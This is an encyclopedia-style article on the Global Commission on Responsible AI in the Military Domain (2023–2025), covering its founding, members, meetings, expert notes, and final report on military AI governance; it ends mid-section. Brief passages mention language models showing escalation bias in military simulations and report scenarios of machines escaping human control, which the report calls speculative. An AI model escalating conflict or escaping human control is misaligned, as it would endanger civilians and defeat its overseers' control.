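# The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM)

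## How the commission was set up and how it worked, 2023 to 2025

The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) was an international group of experts that advised governments, armed forces and companies on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence (AI). No government had to follow its advice. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs launched the commission in February 2023 in The Hague, at the first intergovernmental summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). The commission had a chair, 17 commissioners and 31 advisers, and a Dutch research institute, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), served as its secretariat. It ended its work in September 2025 with a final report, *Responsible by Design*.

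### Why the Dutch government wanted another forum

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the attack. Armed forces also use AI for many other purposes. In the Blueprint for Action from the second REAIM summit (REAIM, 2024), governments listed command and control, intelligence and surveillance, training, information management and logistics among the activities that AI could change. A rule about autonomous weapons may not cover a program that recommends targets to a commander, because a person still decides whether to fire, but a mistake in the program's data can still get civilians killed.

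Before 2023, states had discussed military AI mainly in Geneva, in a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published a month after the Hague summit, says the group had produced only 11 non-binding principles, in 2019, and made no real progress towards a ban. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

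In a letter of July 2022, Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022), the Dutch government presented its planned conference as the response to a motion that the member of parliament Koopmans had tabled in April 2019. (DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) dates the motion to 2021, but the official papers are the better authority.) After the summit, members of the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house, asked why the government had not used it to seek a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. The ministers replied that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to move the subject up the international agenda and improve understanding of it. They did not regard the new forum as a rival to the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva. A ministry memo of 21 April 2023, in the papers of the Eerste Kamer (2023), the Dutch senate,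 described the summit's results as compatible with the Dutch position in those talks.

States that wanted a ban had reason to be more wary of a forum on "responsible" use. Its premise is that militaries will use AI, and it can take up diplomatic effort that might otherwise go into a treaty. Brazil, South Africa and Austria, all critical of autonomous weapons, did not endorse the summit's closing document. A week later, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a legally binding instrument.

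### The summits in The Hague and Seoul

The first summit took place on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. It drew about 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The public part had about 25 panels. On the second day, 80 states met behind closed doors, many represented by ministers. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023), the organisers did not invite Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, Ukraine did not attend, and Israel took part but did not sign. The United States and China endorsed the outcome, but India, which also attended, did not.

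That outcome was the Call to Action, a text of 25 points from REAIM (2023). Its signatories agreed to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when they use AI. They recognised that a state that adopts AI late may find itself at a military disadvantage, and that one that adopts it before enough testing may cause unintended harm. The wording is mild. The text "invites" states to draw up national strategies and "encourages" them to share good practice. Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University who later became one of the commission's advisers, told Sterling that it let states develop military AI as they liked so long as they could call it responsible. "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" she asked. At the same summit, the United States presented its own declaration, whose 12 guidelines were more specific.

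The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, announced the commission separately from the Call, whose 25 points do not mention one, so it was created by one government and had no mandate from the states that endorsed the Call.

The second summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Just Security's *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context* lists South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Kenya and the United Kingdom as hosts. The summit produced the Blueprint for Action. Like the Call, it was not legally binding, but it explained in more detail what responsible use involves. HCSS (2024) summarises it as saying that states should comply with international law, hold humans accountable, make sure that systems are reliable, keep an appropriate degree of human involvement and make AI easier to explain. Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts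 out* that China did not endorse it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, accepted that some states would not endorse it, saying "we will never have the whole world on board" (DW, *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*).

Sources differ on how many states endorsed the two documents. GC REAIM counts 58 for the Call to Action and 63 for the Blueprint. For the Call, Just Security gave 57, DutchNews 60 and Sterling "more than 60". The Call's last point invites all stakeholders worldwide to join, so a late endorsement could explain the difference between 57 and 58. Late endorsements cannot explain why some press totals were higher than the later official one. The reporters were writing on the day and using round numbers, and they may have confused attendance with endorsement, since Reuters ran a photograph of representatives of more than 60 countries who had attended. The Blueprint's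 figures are easier to reconcile, because a growing list would fit Lee's "about 60" on the day, HCSS's count of 61 a week later and the total of 63 by September 2025.

### Mandate, secretariat and money

Hoekstra's ministry first gave the commission a task of definition. It was to raise awareness, clarify how to define AI in the military domain, work out how to develop, manufacture and deploy the technology responsibly, and set out the conditions for governing it effectively. By the time the commission was at work the emphasis had moved to bringing people together. The mission statement from HCSS sets the aim of promoting "mutual awareness and understanding among the many communities" that work on the subject, and through this of supporting new norms and more coherent policy. The initial term was two years. The commission had to produce a strategic report on three matters:

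- what the people and organisations in the field understand by responsible military AI;
- what they need to take into account at each stage of a system's life, from design to use;
- which governance mechanisms could make responsible practice possible.

The commission was slow to start, first meeting in July 2024, 17 months after it was announced. In an April 2023 memo, the ministry still wrote of building up the commission. Byung-se Yun, the commission's chair, writes in his foreword to the final report that he was asked to lead it in early 2024.

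HCSS took on the secretariat at the ministry's request and staffed it with three people. Michel Rademaker headed it, Tim Sweijs was scientific adviser, and Sofia Romansky coordinated the project and acted as penholder, the person who keeps the master text and writes changes into it.

Little is public about the commission's funding. HCSS gives no budget on its page about the commission. The final report acknowledges institutions that took part in or supported meetings and other activities, including the Brookings Institution in Washington, the British Foreign Office and the University of Edinburgh Law School, but does not distinguish money from rooms and staff time. Yun also thanks the Dutch and South Korean governments for their support. In January 2025, eight months before the commission closed, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, proposed that states which had endorsed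 the Blueprint should pay into the commission so that it could take on a larger mandate and help put the Blueprint into practice.

The record on the commission's independence is mixed. A government letter to the Tweede Kamer describes the members as independent, and the final report presents itself as the independent judgement of the chair and commissioners. No Dutch official was a commissioner. But the ministry had created the commission and chosen its secretariat, both it and the Dutch defence ministry commented on the text, and the two ministers wrote the opening foreword. Nothing published shows that the ministry dictated a conclusion.

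### The members

Yun is a former foreign minister of South Korea and chairs the Seoul International Law Academy. Some HCSS pages call him "co-chair", but the final report names him alone as chair. HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* shows Marietje Schaake among the European commissioners, but she is not on the final list, which has these 17 names.

| Commissioner | Post | Region on HCSS's map |
|---|---|---|
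| Patricia Adusei-Poku | Ghana Data Protection Commission | Africa |
| Saeed Aldhaheri | University of Dubai | Middle East and North Africa |
| Nehal Bhuta | University of Edinburgh | Europe |
| Thompson Chengeta | Liverpool John Moores University | Africa |
| Mary (Missy) Cummings | George Mason University, US | North America |
| Denise Garcia | Northeastern University, US | Latin America |
| Michael Horowitz | University of Pennsylvania | North America |
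| Pak Shun Ng | Singapore Ministry of Defence | Asia |
| Mary Ellen O'Connell | University of Notre Dame, US | North America |
| Kenneth Payne | King's College London | Europe |
| Balaraman Ravindran | Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Asia |
| Stuart Russell | University of California | North America |
| Jeroen van den Hoven | Delft University of Technology | Europe |
| Jimena Viveros | IQuilibriumAI | Central America |
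| Toby Walsh | UNSW AI Institute, Australia | Oceania |
| Bruce Watson | National security and cybersecurity centres in Canada and Africa | Africa |
| Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Asia |

The map shows the commissioners spread more evenly across regions than their workplaces were. It lists Garcia under Latin America and Chengeta under Africa, but Garcia teaches in the United States and Chengeta in England. Eight of the 17 commissioners worked at American or British universities.

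The group's members differed widely in outlook. Russell, a computer scientist, and O'Connell, an international lawyer, have both argued for banning autonomous weapons. At the Hague summit, Russell had questioned whether the idea of "responsible AI" could prevent unethical military uses. Horowitz, a political scientist, had worked on policy for new military technology at the US Department of Defense, which has preferred guidelines to a ban. Van den Hoven is an ethicist of technology, and Payne is a scholar of strategy. Zeng, an AI researcher, was the only commissioner from China, and two Chinese legal scholars, Li Qiang and Fan Yang, were among the advisers. The final report still listed all three, a year after China had declined to endorse the Blueprint.

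The 31 advisers formed the Expert Advisory Group, which included Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark, Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Giacomo Persi Paoli and Yasmin Afina of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Dorsey also joined (Utrecht University, *Jessica Dorsey appointed as Expert Advisor for GC REAIM*), about a year after she called the Call to Action too weak. Several advisers wrote signed policy notes in 2025 as material for the final report.

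Academics dominated, but the commission also included serving officials. Ng is a brigadier general in Singapore's defence ministry, and Adusei-Poku works for a state regulator. Among the advisers, Adam Hepworth was a lieutenant colonel in the Australian Army and Roy Lindelauf taught at the Netherlands Defence Academy. Industry was almost absent. Viveros ran her own firm and one adviser, Ariel Conn, worked partly as a consultant, but HCSS lists nobody from an arms manufacturer or a large AI developer. This was a real gap, because the commission's advice was partly meant for industry. HCSS also lists nobody with a post in Russia, Ukraine or Israel, three countries that have recently used AI in war.

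### The meetings

The commission met in person five times, usually for two or three days, with a symposium for local experts attached.

The first meeting was in Washington on 8 and 9 July 2024, around that year's NATO summit, with Brookings as partner. On 10 July the members discussed their preliminary conclusions with outside experts at a symposium they organised with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank (HCSS, *GC REAIM Meeting Washington DC*, 2024).

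The commission held its second meeting in Seoul on 11 September 2024, the day after the REAIM summit closed there. The Seoul International Law Academy, which Yun chairs, supported the meeting and a symposium the next day. According to HCSS's *Second GC REAIM Meeting Seoul, South Korea* (2024), the members reviewed the summit and planned the commission's "workstreams", small groups that each handled part of the subject. At the summit, commissioners had spoken in plenary sessions, run three panels in the commission's name and led the table discussions at a working lunch for heads of delegation. In closing remarks that South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) published, the host looked forward to the commission's recommendations in 2025.

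The commission met in Stellenbosch, South Africa, from 12 to 14 November 2024 to consolidate its workstreams and settle a work plan for the next year. Its host was the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Unit at Stellenbosch University's military faculty. Dalton (2024), in *Shaping Responsible Military AI*, describes a symposium on peace and security, ethics and governance, with an address by South Africa's deputy defence minister, Bantu Holomisa. In HCSS's *Third GC REAIM Meeting Stellenbosch, South Africa* (2024), the secretariat wrote that the commission had "directly contributed" to the Blueprint and that its perceived legitimacy had risen significantly. The secretariat was assessing its own project, and it identified no passage that the commissioners had supplied. Their influence on the Blueprint's wording is not well documented, although their presence at the Seoul summit is.

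The fourth meeting, in Abu Dhabi from 6 to 8 May 2025, was for drafting. TRENDS Research & Advisory, an Emirati think tank, hosted it with additional support from the British Foreign Office, according to HCSS's *Fourth GC REAIM Meeting Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates* (2025). This time, industry representatives spoke. TRENDS's *Call for Ethical Governance of AI in Defense During TRENDS Symposium* (2025) lists speakers from EDGE Group, the Emirati arms manufacturer, and the consultancy PwC, as well as a brigadier general from the Spanish defence ministry.

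The last meeting was at HCSS's offices on 24 and 25 June 2025, while NATO leaders were in The Hague for their summit. The secretariat was then finalising the report, and HCSS's *Fifth GC REAIM Meeting The Hague* describes the meeting as a chance to reflect on the whole process. The commission invited military attachés to a discussion the day before the meeting began and held a closing symposium on 26 June.

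HCSS sometimes called these gatherings "regional meetings", but they were separate from the REAIM Regional Consultations, which governments ran to hear from other governments before each summit. In the first half of 2024, consultations took place in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and elsewhere. Mwende (2024), in *Nairobi hosts first workshop on responsible use of AI in military*, reported that 12 African states, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana and South Africa, took part in the two-day Nairobi session. Afina, one of the commission's advisers, wrote up the 2024 round for UNIDIR. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) covers the 2025 round, which included sessions in Geneva, Islamabad and Nairobi. The commission drew on the consultations for its report, but the states that attended did not instruct it.

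### Drafting, review and closure

Eight commissioners led or co-led the workstreams: Bhuta, Chengeta, Garcia, O'Connell, Russell, van den Hoven, Viveros and Watson. A drafting committee of five (Chengeta, Garcia, Horowitz, van den Hoven and Viveros) then played the central role in shaping the text, with Romansky as penholder. Three advisers (Zena Assaad, Conn and Dorsey) reviewed drafts throughout. The advisers also met separately in Edinburgh.

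Outsiders commented at two points. In February and March 2025 the commission ran what it called a red-teaming exercise, in which reviewers look for the weak places in a draft. In July and August it used a silent procedure, a diplomatic device under which a text stands unless someone objects before a deadline. GC REAIM thanks the contributors to both rounds in a single list:

- **Governments:** the defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore, and the foreign and defence ministries of the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom.
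- **Organisations:** the International Committee of the Red Cross, SIPRI, the NATO Innovation Fund and the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, a US-based research and advocacy group.
- **Individuals without a listed affiliation:** Rosanna Fanni and Heidy Khlaaf.

Five of the six governments had hosted a REAIM summit, and Spain was about to host one. The list includes no American or Chinese ministry, although the United States had endorsed both summit documents. Two of the outside organisations, SIPRI and the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, each had a member among the advisers. The review therefore tested the draft mainly on governments and institutions that already supported the process.

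Only the chair and the commissioners are responsible for the report. It states that it does not necessarily reflect the views of the advisers or their organisations, and the governments that commented on it did not endorse it by doing so. Responsibility within the commission was collective, so the text had to be acceptable to Russell and O'Connell as well as to Horowitz and Ng.

The Dutch government's letter to the Tweede Kamer dates the report to 23 September 2025, while *Responsible by Design*, a notice from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives 24 September. The commission ended its work when the report was published, and HCSS now lists the chair, commissioners and experts as former members.

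## How the commission analysed military AI

Military uses of AI range from recruitment software to missile defence. The commission therefore had to work out what "responsible" means in very different settings and decide which uses most need rules. Its experts did much of the groundwork in short signed papers called expert policy notes.

### The expert policy notes

The notes appeared in April and May 2025, around the time of the drafting meeting in Abu Dhabi. HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications* lists nine, but the final report cites at least 16. Most of the authors were advisers, and a few, such as Adebayo Okeowo and Keketso Kgomosotho, came from outside the commission. The British Foreign Office paid for the series. The authors chose their own topics, and a disclaimer states that the notes do not represent the views of the commission as a whole.

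In *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) argue that the meaning of a principle such as transparency depends on where and when a force uses the system. An underwater vehicle looking for mines works with noisy data and often has to decide in real time, so its operator needs to see the confidence level of each classification. A satellite follows a predictable orbit and has hours or days to avoid a collision, so engineers have time to check the calculation in detail.

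The analysis sorts such cases into 75 contexts by combining five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), five types of operation (offensive and defensive, each with or without physical force, plus support) and three phases of conflict (peace, the "grey zone" of hostile acts short of war, and high-intensity war). One context is defensive cyber work in the grey zone, where software that protects an electricity grid often has to act before a person could approve each step. The analysis therefore places human control earlier: people design the software to behave predictably, keep its actions traceable and make sure that a countermeasure does not disrupt civilian services.

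The framework sorts cases into 75 contexts, but the note does not provide a finished set of rules for any of them. In the longer paper behind the framework, *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain*, Meerveld and colleagues use the term "normative uncertainty" for the problem of having principles but not knowing what they require in a particular operation. The note leaves the answers to discussions among operators, engineers, lawyers and ethicists about each context, and to a database of past AI failures. It also acknowledges that real missions often fall into several contexts at once.

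*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) focuses on one legal judgement, whether an attack is proportionate. Under international humanitarian law, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The test is what a reasonable, competent commander would decide in good faith with the information available at the time. No formula can give the answer, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit.

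Armed forces had started to quantify this judgement before they used AI. Some, notably those of the United States, have used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". If the expected number of civilian deaths is below this value, an officer may approve the strike without asking a superior. Dorsey objects that a fixed number can displace case-by-case judgement. She cites an operator who told *+972 Magazine* that Israeli forces needed no special permission to bomb anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform, even if 20 civilians would die. She thinks AI makes the problem worse because software produces casualty estimates and target lists faster than people can check them.

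Her argument is more convincing on speed than on numbers. A cut-off also sends the strikes with the highest expected toll to a more senior officer, and even a rough estimate gives a commander something to weigh. She also writes that deterministic data processing leaves no room for uncertainty, but Meerveld and Lindelauf describe military systems that output probabilities. The greater danger may be that a hurried officer treats "80 per cent likely" as "yes". In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, Dorsey (2025) later put more emphasis on the duty to take constant care and exhaust all precautions before and while weighing proportionality.

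Other notes left narrower traces in the final report:

- **Vincent Boulanin** wrote about generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, in weapon systems. GC REAIM cites him on reporting incidents and on testing systems more often if they keep learning in use. Its own list of weaknesses in such models includes plausible falsehoods, agreement with a user's mistakes and poor performance on unfamiliar data.
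- **Ingvild Bode** wrote about emerging norms of human control. The final report cites her note on the risks of decision-support software, and draws on her earlier articles for the idea that norms also grow from the bottom up. On this view, if armed forces routinely approve targets within seconds, their habit begins to define what counts as acceptable control.
- **Adebayo Okeowo** wrote about minerals and personal data taken from Africa to develop military AI. The final report cites him in a box on the environment, which links demand for rare earths to deforestation, water pollution, displacement and local conflict. The box leaves out the personal data.

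### Choosing which uses need governing most

The final report divides military work into 12 activities and rates each of them low, moderate or high on four criteria:

- how far the use differs from civilian AI;
- how far it involves safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people, cause serious damage or make a mission fail;
- how far it depends on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote;
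- how far a fault could spread through connected systems.

| Activity | Differs from civilian AI | Safety-critical | Machine learning | Knock-on effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Human and legal resources | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Research, development and testing | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Procurement | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
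| Training | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Logistics | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Health and medicine | Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Command, control and communications | High | High | High | High |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | Moderate to high | High | High | High |
| Platforms and weapons | High | High | High | High |
| Human augmentation | Moderate to high | High | Moderate | Moderate |
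| Cyber and information | High | High | High | High |

Health and medicine scores low on the first criterion because military medicine overlaps heavily with civilian practice. GC REAIM gives this overlap as its reason for lowering the priority of medicine, even though medicine scores high on safety because a mistake can kill a patient. Medicine depends moderately on machine learning, and its risk of knock-on effects is low.

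Command, control and communications scores high on every criterion. The software is part of structures that only armed forces have, lives depend on it, machine learning is central to it, and a fault can affect every other operational activity. The commission therefore made it a priority, along with intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; platforms and weapons; and cyber and information. It added that research and testing, procurement and training also need attention, because mistakes in them affect later stages whether or not the staff use AI.

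The final report does not explain how to combine the four ratings. No set of weights could move another activity above the top four areas, because each of them scores at least as high as every lower-ranked activity on all four criteria. Further down, the order depends on the weights. If low counts as 0, moderate as 1 and high as 2, medicine ranks above training once safety weighs more than civilian difference and knock-on effects combined. The decision to set medicine aside therefore depends on how the criteria are weighted. It also assumes that civilian rules, or something like them, will protect patients in military hospitals.

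The ratings are less well supported than the ranking. According to a footnote, they are based on the members' collective input at meetings and during drafting. The table includes no individual scores or record of disagreement, so an outsider could not repeat the exercise. The categories are also very broad. "Platforms and weapons" covers both the close-in guns that have defended warships against missiles since the 1980s and Russia's V2U drone, which can attack after losing contact with its operator. The final report cites Meerveld and Lindelauf's 75 contexts with approval, but its table does not separate peace from war or sea from land.

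The report illustrates the activities with "examples as of 2025", some of which were already old. Its sources for Australian radio transcription and for a robot dog controlled by brain signals date from 2021 and 2022. ChatBIT, a Chinese military language model built on Meta's Llama, belongs to a generation that far stronger models have since replaced. The British cyber agents were still in development. The report also found no AI system in regular use for decisions by national leaders, such as whether to start or end a war. This picture of 2025 is a poor guide to what armed forces could do with AI by late 2026.

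### Decision-support systems

GC REAIM covers decision-support software in a two-part case study rather than in the table, because armed forces use it across many activities. Such software can describe a situation, predict what may happen or recommend an action. Singapore's armed forces, for example, have been testing and gradually introducing a command system that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options. The case study also mentions reports that decision-support software has been widely used in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

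Its main worry is that a person may keep the formal power to decide but stop exercising judgement. It describes four ways in which this can happen:

- **Automation bias:** a user accepts the software's recommendation even when other evidence, or the law, points the other way.
- **Anchoring:** an early estimate pulls later judgements towards it. If the software first predicts five civilian deaths, a commander may stay close to five after new information suggests 20.
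- **Cognitive offloading:** people leave the mental work to the machine and come to depend on it.
- **Deskilling:** commanders who rely on the software repeatedly lose the ability to assess proportionality without it.

The list closely follows Dorsey's note, and the evidence behind it is uneven. For automation bias, the final report can cite research on aircraft cockpits and work on national security decisions by Lauren Kahn and the commissioner Michael Horowitz. For deskilling, Dorsey cites a paper on AI-assisted design. That paper did not study commanders, though it is reasonable to expect the same effect in them.

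The final report finds "little empirical evidence" that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm, although supporters of these systems often promise greater precision. The finding does not show that AI increases harm, which would require a comparison with similar strikes planned without AI. The report describes other uses as more promising, such as finding safe corridors, locating civilians and correcting faulty estimates of collateral damage.

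Elsewhere the report claims more than its sources support. It states as fact that autonomous weapons have a "war bias", but cites *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which is about language models, not weapons. It also says that empirical evidence reveals repeated failures to obey humanitarian law. For this it cites a 2021 chapter on accountability by Jimena Viveros, a commissioner, and a worldwide review of AI policies, neither of which is an obvious source for what happened in particular strikes. This falls short of the report's own requirement that claims about risks and benefits rest on evidence.

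### Law and responsibility

The commission starts from the position that existing international law covers military AI. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force. International humanitarian law governs how the parties fight an armed conflict, and human rights law applies both in war and outside it, for example when soldiers help to police a border. The same facial-recognition program can therefore come under different rules depending on its task. States must also take reasonable precautions, and the standard of reasonableness changes as risks and testing methods develop.

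Several notes examined how this law relates to newer principles. HCSS's *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), by the adviser Rain Liivoja, explains that states wrote guiding principles because they had no legal framework specific to military AI and were unsure how to interpret existing law. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, start from the tools that governments already use for other military technology, from treaties to non-binding guidelines. Kgomosotho's note, also published by HCSS, warns against adopting new AI terms uncritically. It cites the drone wars, when terms such as "targeted killings", which states still dispute, were used to fit new practices into existing law. The same caution applies to "responsible AI", since a vague adjective can obscure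 a duty that the law states clearly.

GC REAIM distinguishes legal from moral responsibility, and holds that both include duties about future conduct and accountability for past conduct. People and states must obey the law and answer for breaking it. Someone may also have a moral duty to see that a thing is done, and may later deserve blame, owe compensation or have to explain what went wrong.

Suppose a program marks a family car as a military vehicle and an officer approves a strike on it. The state is responsible for what its forces do. The officer may face criminal charges, but a court must establish the officer's state of mind. A superior who knew or should have known of a crime by subordinates is liable for failing to prevent or punish it. This doctrine applies only between people, so a commander cannot blame the program as if it were a subordinate. The company that built the program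 has no direct liability under international law, although the commission expects it to design against such errors.

If everyone acted reasonably on a bad output, there may be nobody who had the state of mind that a war crime requires. The commission proposes sharing responsibility among the people and institutions that plan, build, test, buy and use a system, and cites a note by the adviser Seumas Miller for this idea. Sharing responsibility gives more people a reason to catch the error early. It can also let each of them blame somebody else, so the lifecycle measures include a written map of who is responsible for what.

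In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, published by Perry World House in November 2025, the advisers Zena Assaad and Dorsey applied similar reasoning to decision-support systems, arguing that militaries must build legality into the systems' whole lifecycle. This was still not routine in June 2026, when *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, published by Opinio Juris, argued that discussions too often leave legal review and accountability to the end user.

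The final report is less definite about how much a person must do at the moment of attack. It says that leaving humans out of critical decisions on force would undermine ethical military conduct, but accepts that the need for oversight varies with the task and that some older weapons already work with little or none. Both positions fit its preference for "context-appropriate" judgement and control, a phrase that commissioners who wanted a ban and those who preferred guidelines could both accept. In a separate policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode argues for looking at human agency instead of control alone. The commission adopted that language. At a minimum, it requires an officer to understand the relevant facts and likely consequences, since without that knowledge even an officer with the power to say no cannot make an informed decision.

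### Nuclear weapons and artificial general intelligence

GC REAIM argues that AI could either strengthen or weaken nuclear stability. Faster data processing could give leaders earlier warning and more time to think. But AI in nuclear command systems could also give an enemy new ways to feed those systems false signals, especially if they connect to wider networks. Faster operations also create a danger, because a government that fears losing its arsenal in a rapid strike has a reason to fire first.

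According to the report, current AI probably could not make the battlefield transparent. The report also describes a fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches human ability across most mental tasks, might improve ocean surveillance enough to expose weapons that a country hides at sea so that it can retaliate after an attack. This fear is not the reason given for the report's recommendation that humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The report recommends this because the decision requires moral, legal and strategic considerations.

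The report otherwise covers AGI only in one short box. It calls scenarios in which machines escape human control speculative, and says that only a handful of states could afford to join a race for AGI. It adds that uncertainty about AGI already affects stability, because military planners take into account the possibility that it will be built. In a related passage on weapons of mass destruction, it suggests that AI may not yet help much more than an internet search. This cautious judgement was about the models of 2025 and cannot be assumed to hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

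## What the final report recommends

The central idea of the final report is responsibility by design, which means building legal and ethical compliance into military AI systems from the earliest stage of development, and into the organisations that use them. A lawyer who joins a targeting project at the start can influence which data the program learns from, what it shows an officer and where the army may use it, while one who first sees the program in wartime can do little more than accept or reject its proposals. GC REAIM's general rule is that if the commission thinks something ought to happen, somebody must actively design for it.

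The commission cites earlier work that took this approach: research by its adviser Yasmin Afina on humanitarian law in the development of targeting software, and "Lawful by Design", an initiative that tries to connect companies' development work with governments' legal reviews. The commission puts more weight than they do on institutions such as training schools and purchasing offices. It also accepts that designing for legal compliance cannot guarantee accurate results, because accuracy also depends on the setting and the users.

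The report's advice has four layers: guiding principles, core recommendations, recommendations for the AI system's lifecycle, and guidance for particular groups. These were the commission's first concrete proposals. Its earlier submission to the United Nations contained none because members were still discussing them.

### The principles and core recommendations

The first of the three principles requires military AI to comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles, to preserve human life and peace for present and future generations. The second requires structured design and testing that protect human agency, and engineering that leaves "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions" with human operators. The third requires institutions to give people the training and tools they need to make informed decisions.

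The second principle fits badly with the commission's proposal to share responsibility. An operator is often the most junior person involved and had no say in the design. Read literally, the principle could leave the operator to take the blame for a mistake that a company or a ministry made years earlier.

GC REAIM then makes five core recommendations.

| Core recommendation | What it would require of a state |
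|---|---|
| 1. Base military AI on international law and ethical principles | Spell out which uses are unlawful, and turn the principles into technical, operational and organisational guidelines |
| 2. Agree, in legally binding form, that humans keep control of the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons | Join an international agreement or, according to the explanation, issue a national policy declaration |
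| 3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life | Organise legal and ethical evaluation, training, testing, risk assessment and compliance checks, and give companies incentives to design responsibly |
| 4. Set up a permanent dialogue among states, armed forces, industry and civil society | Take part in a yearly REAIM meeting, which could later move to an existing secretariat or into the UN |
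| 5. Create a central network of experts | Contribute knowledge to a shared hub that would keep trusted records, look out for new developments and help states build capacity |

The third recommendation would change the daily work of a defence ministry the most, and a state can carry it out alone. The fourth and fifth depend on other states and on funding.

The commission wanted every state to be able to adapt the advice to its own starting point and priorities. This makes the recommendations easier to accept but harder to check. None of the five sets a deadline or assigns an outside body to verify what a government has done.

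### An example: buying a system that proposes targets

The lifecycle recommendations build on a framework from the standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The framework's nine stages may overlap or come in a different order. In a hypothetical example of how the advice would work, a defence ministry wants software that analyses drone video and intercepted radio messages and proposes artillery targets.

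In the first stage, before anyone writes code, the ministry has to say why it needs the system and what the system's limits are. It decides that the army will use the software against military vehicles in open country and will not use it in towns.

The next step is the legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, obliges states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. GC REAIM applies this to AI systems that count as means or methods of warfare. The third core recommendation is broader and asks for legal evaluation of AI systems whether or not they are weapons. It would therefore cover the ministry's software even if the ministry argued that the software needs no review because it only gives advice.

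The ministry also writes down who is responsible for what. The company answers for the quality of the training data, the purchasing office for the tests in the contract, the brigade commander for the decision to use the software in a given area, and the duty officer for each approval. SIPRI (2026) describes military procurement as the link between a force's strategic needs and its operational capabilities, a process that includes dealing with industry. The contract is the ministry's best chance to demand access to test results and system records, because it has much less power to insist once it has paid.

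The software keeps an audit trail that records, for every proposal, the data, the software version, what the officer saw and how long the officer took to decide. If a strike kills a farmer, investigators can check whether the officer spent two minutes or two seconds on the decision. But *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the American defence institute DKI APCSS, warns that being able to trace a decision is not the same as holding someone accountable for it. Even a complete log achieves little unless a superior or prosecutor acts on it.

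The framework requires political leaders and commanders, as well as duty officers, to be trained in how the system can fail. A useful exercise would mix wrong proposals in with correct ones and see how many the officers catch.

A year later, the company supplies an update. The old version found 80 per cent of enemy rocket launchers and mistook 1 per cent of tractors for launchers. The new one finds 90 per cent of launchers but mistakes 3 per cent of tractors for them. The company can truthfully advertise better detection, yet for every 1,000 tractors the software now flags 30 as targets instead of 10. The ministry will discover this only if it repeats its testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the checks that a system does what it should, and measures both missed launchers and misidentified tractors.

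Even thorough tests can mislead if the developer knows them in advance. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) proposes that hostile auditors use undisclosed benchmarks. Chateigner applies this and other safeguards to eight documented cases from 1988 to 2025 to examine what each safeguard would have changed. Each addressed a known type of failure, but none was enough alone.

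Suppose an officer then rejects a proposal because the supposed launcher is pulling a plough. The error could easily go unreported because no one died, but an incident report lets the company correct the fault and warns other brigades. Military secrecy makes such reporting harder, especially when several countries use the same product.

The last stage is a decision to keep, change or retire the system. When the enemy starts using different vehicles, the old training data no longer match them. If the ministry retires the software, it should remove every working copy but keep the records, because an investigation may begin years after a strike.

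All of this depends on somebody having the authority to stop the project. A legal adviser who finds a serious fault during a war will face pressure from a commander who wants the software that week.

### Four design techniques

The commission also offers four techniques for building human moral judgement into a system. Each could help in the artillery case but has a weakness.

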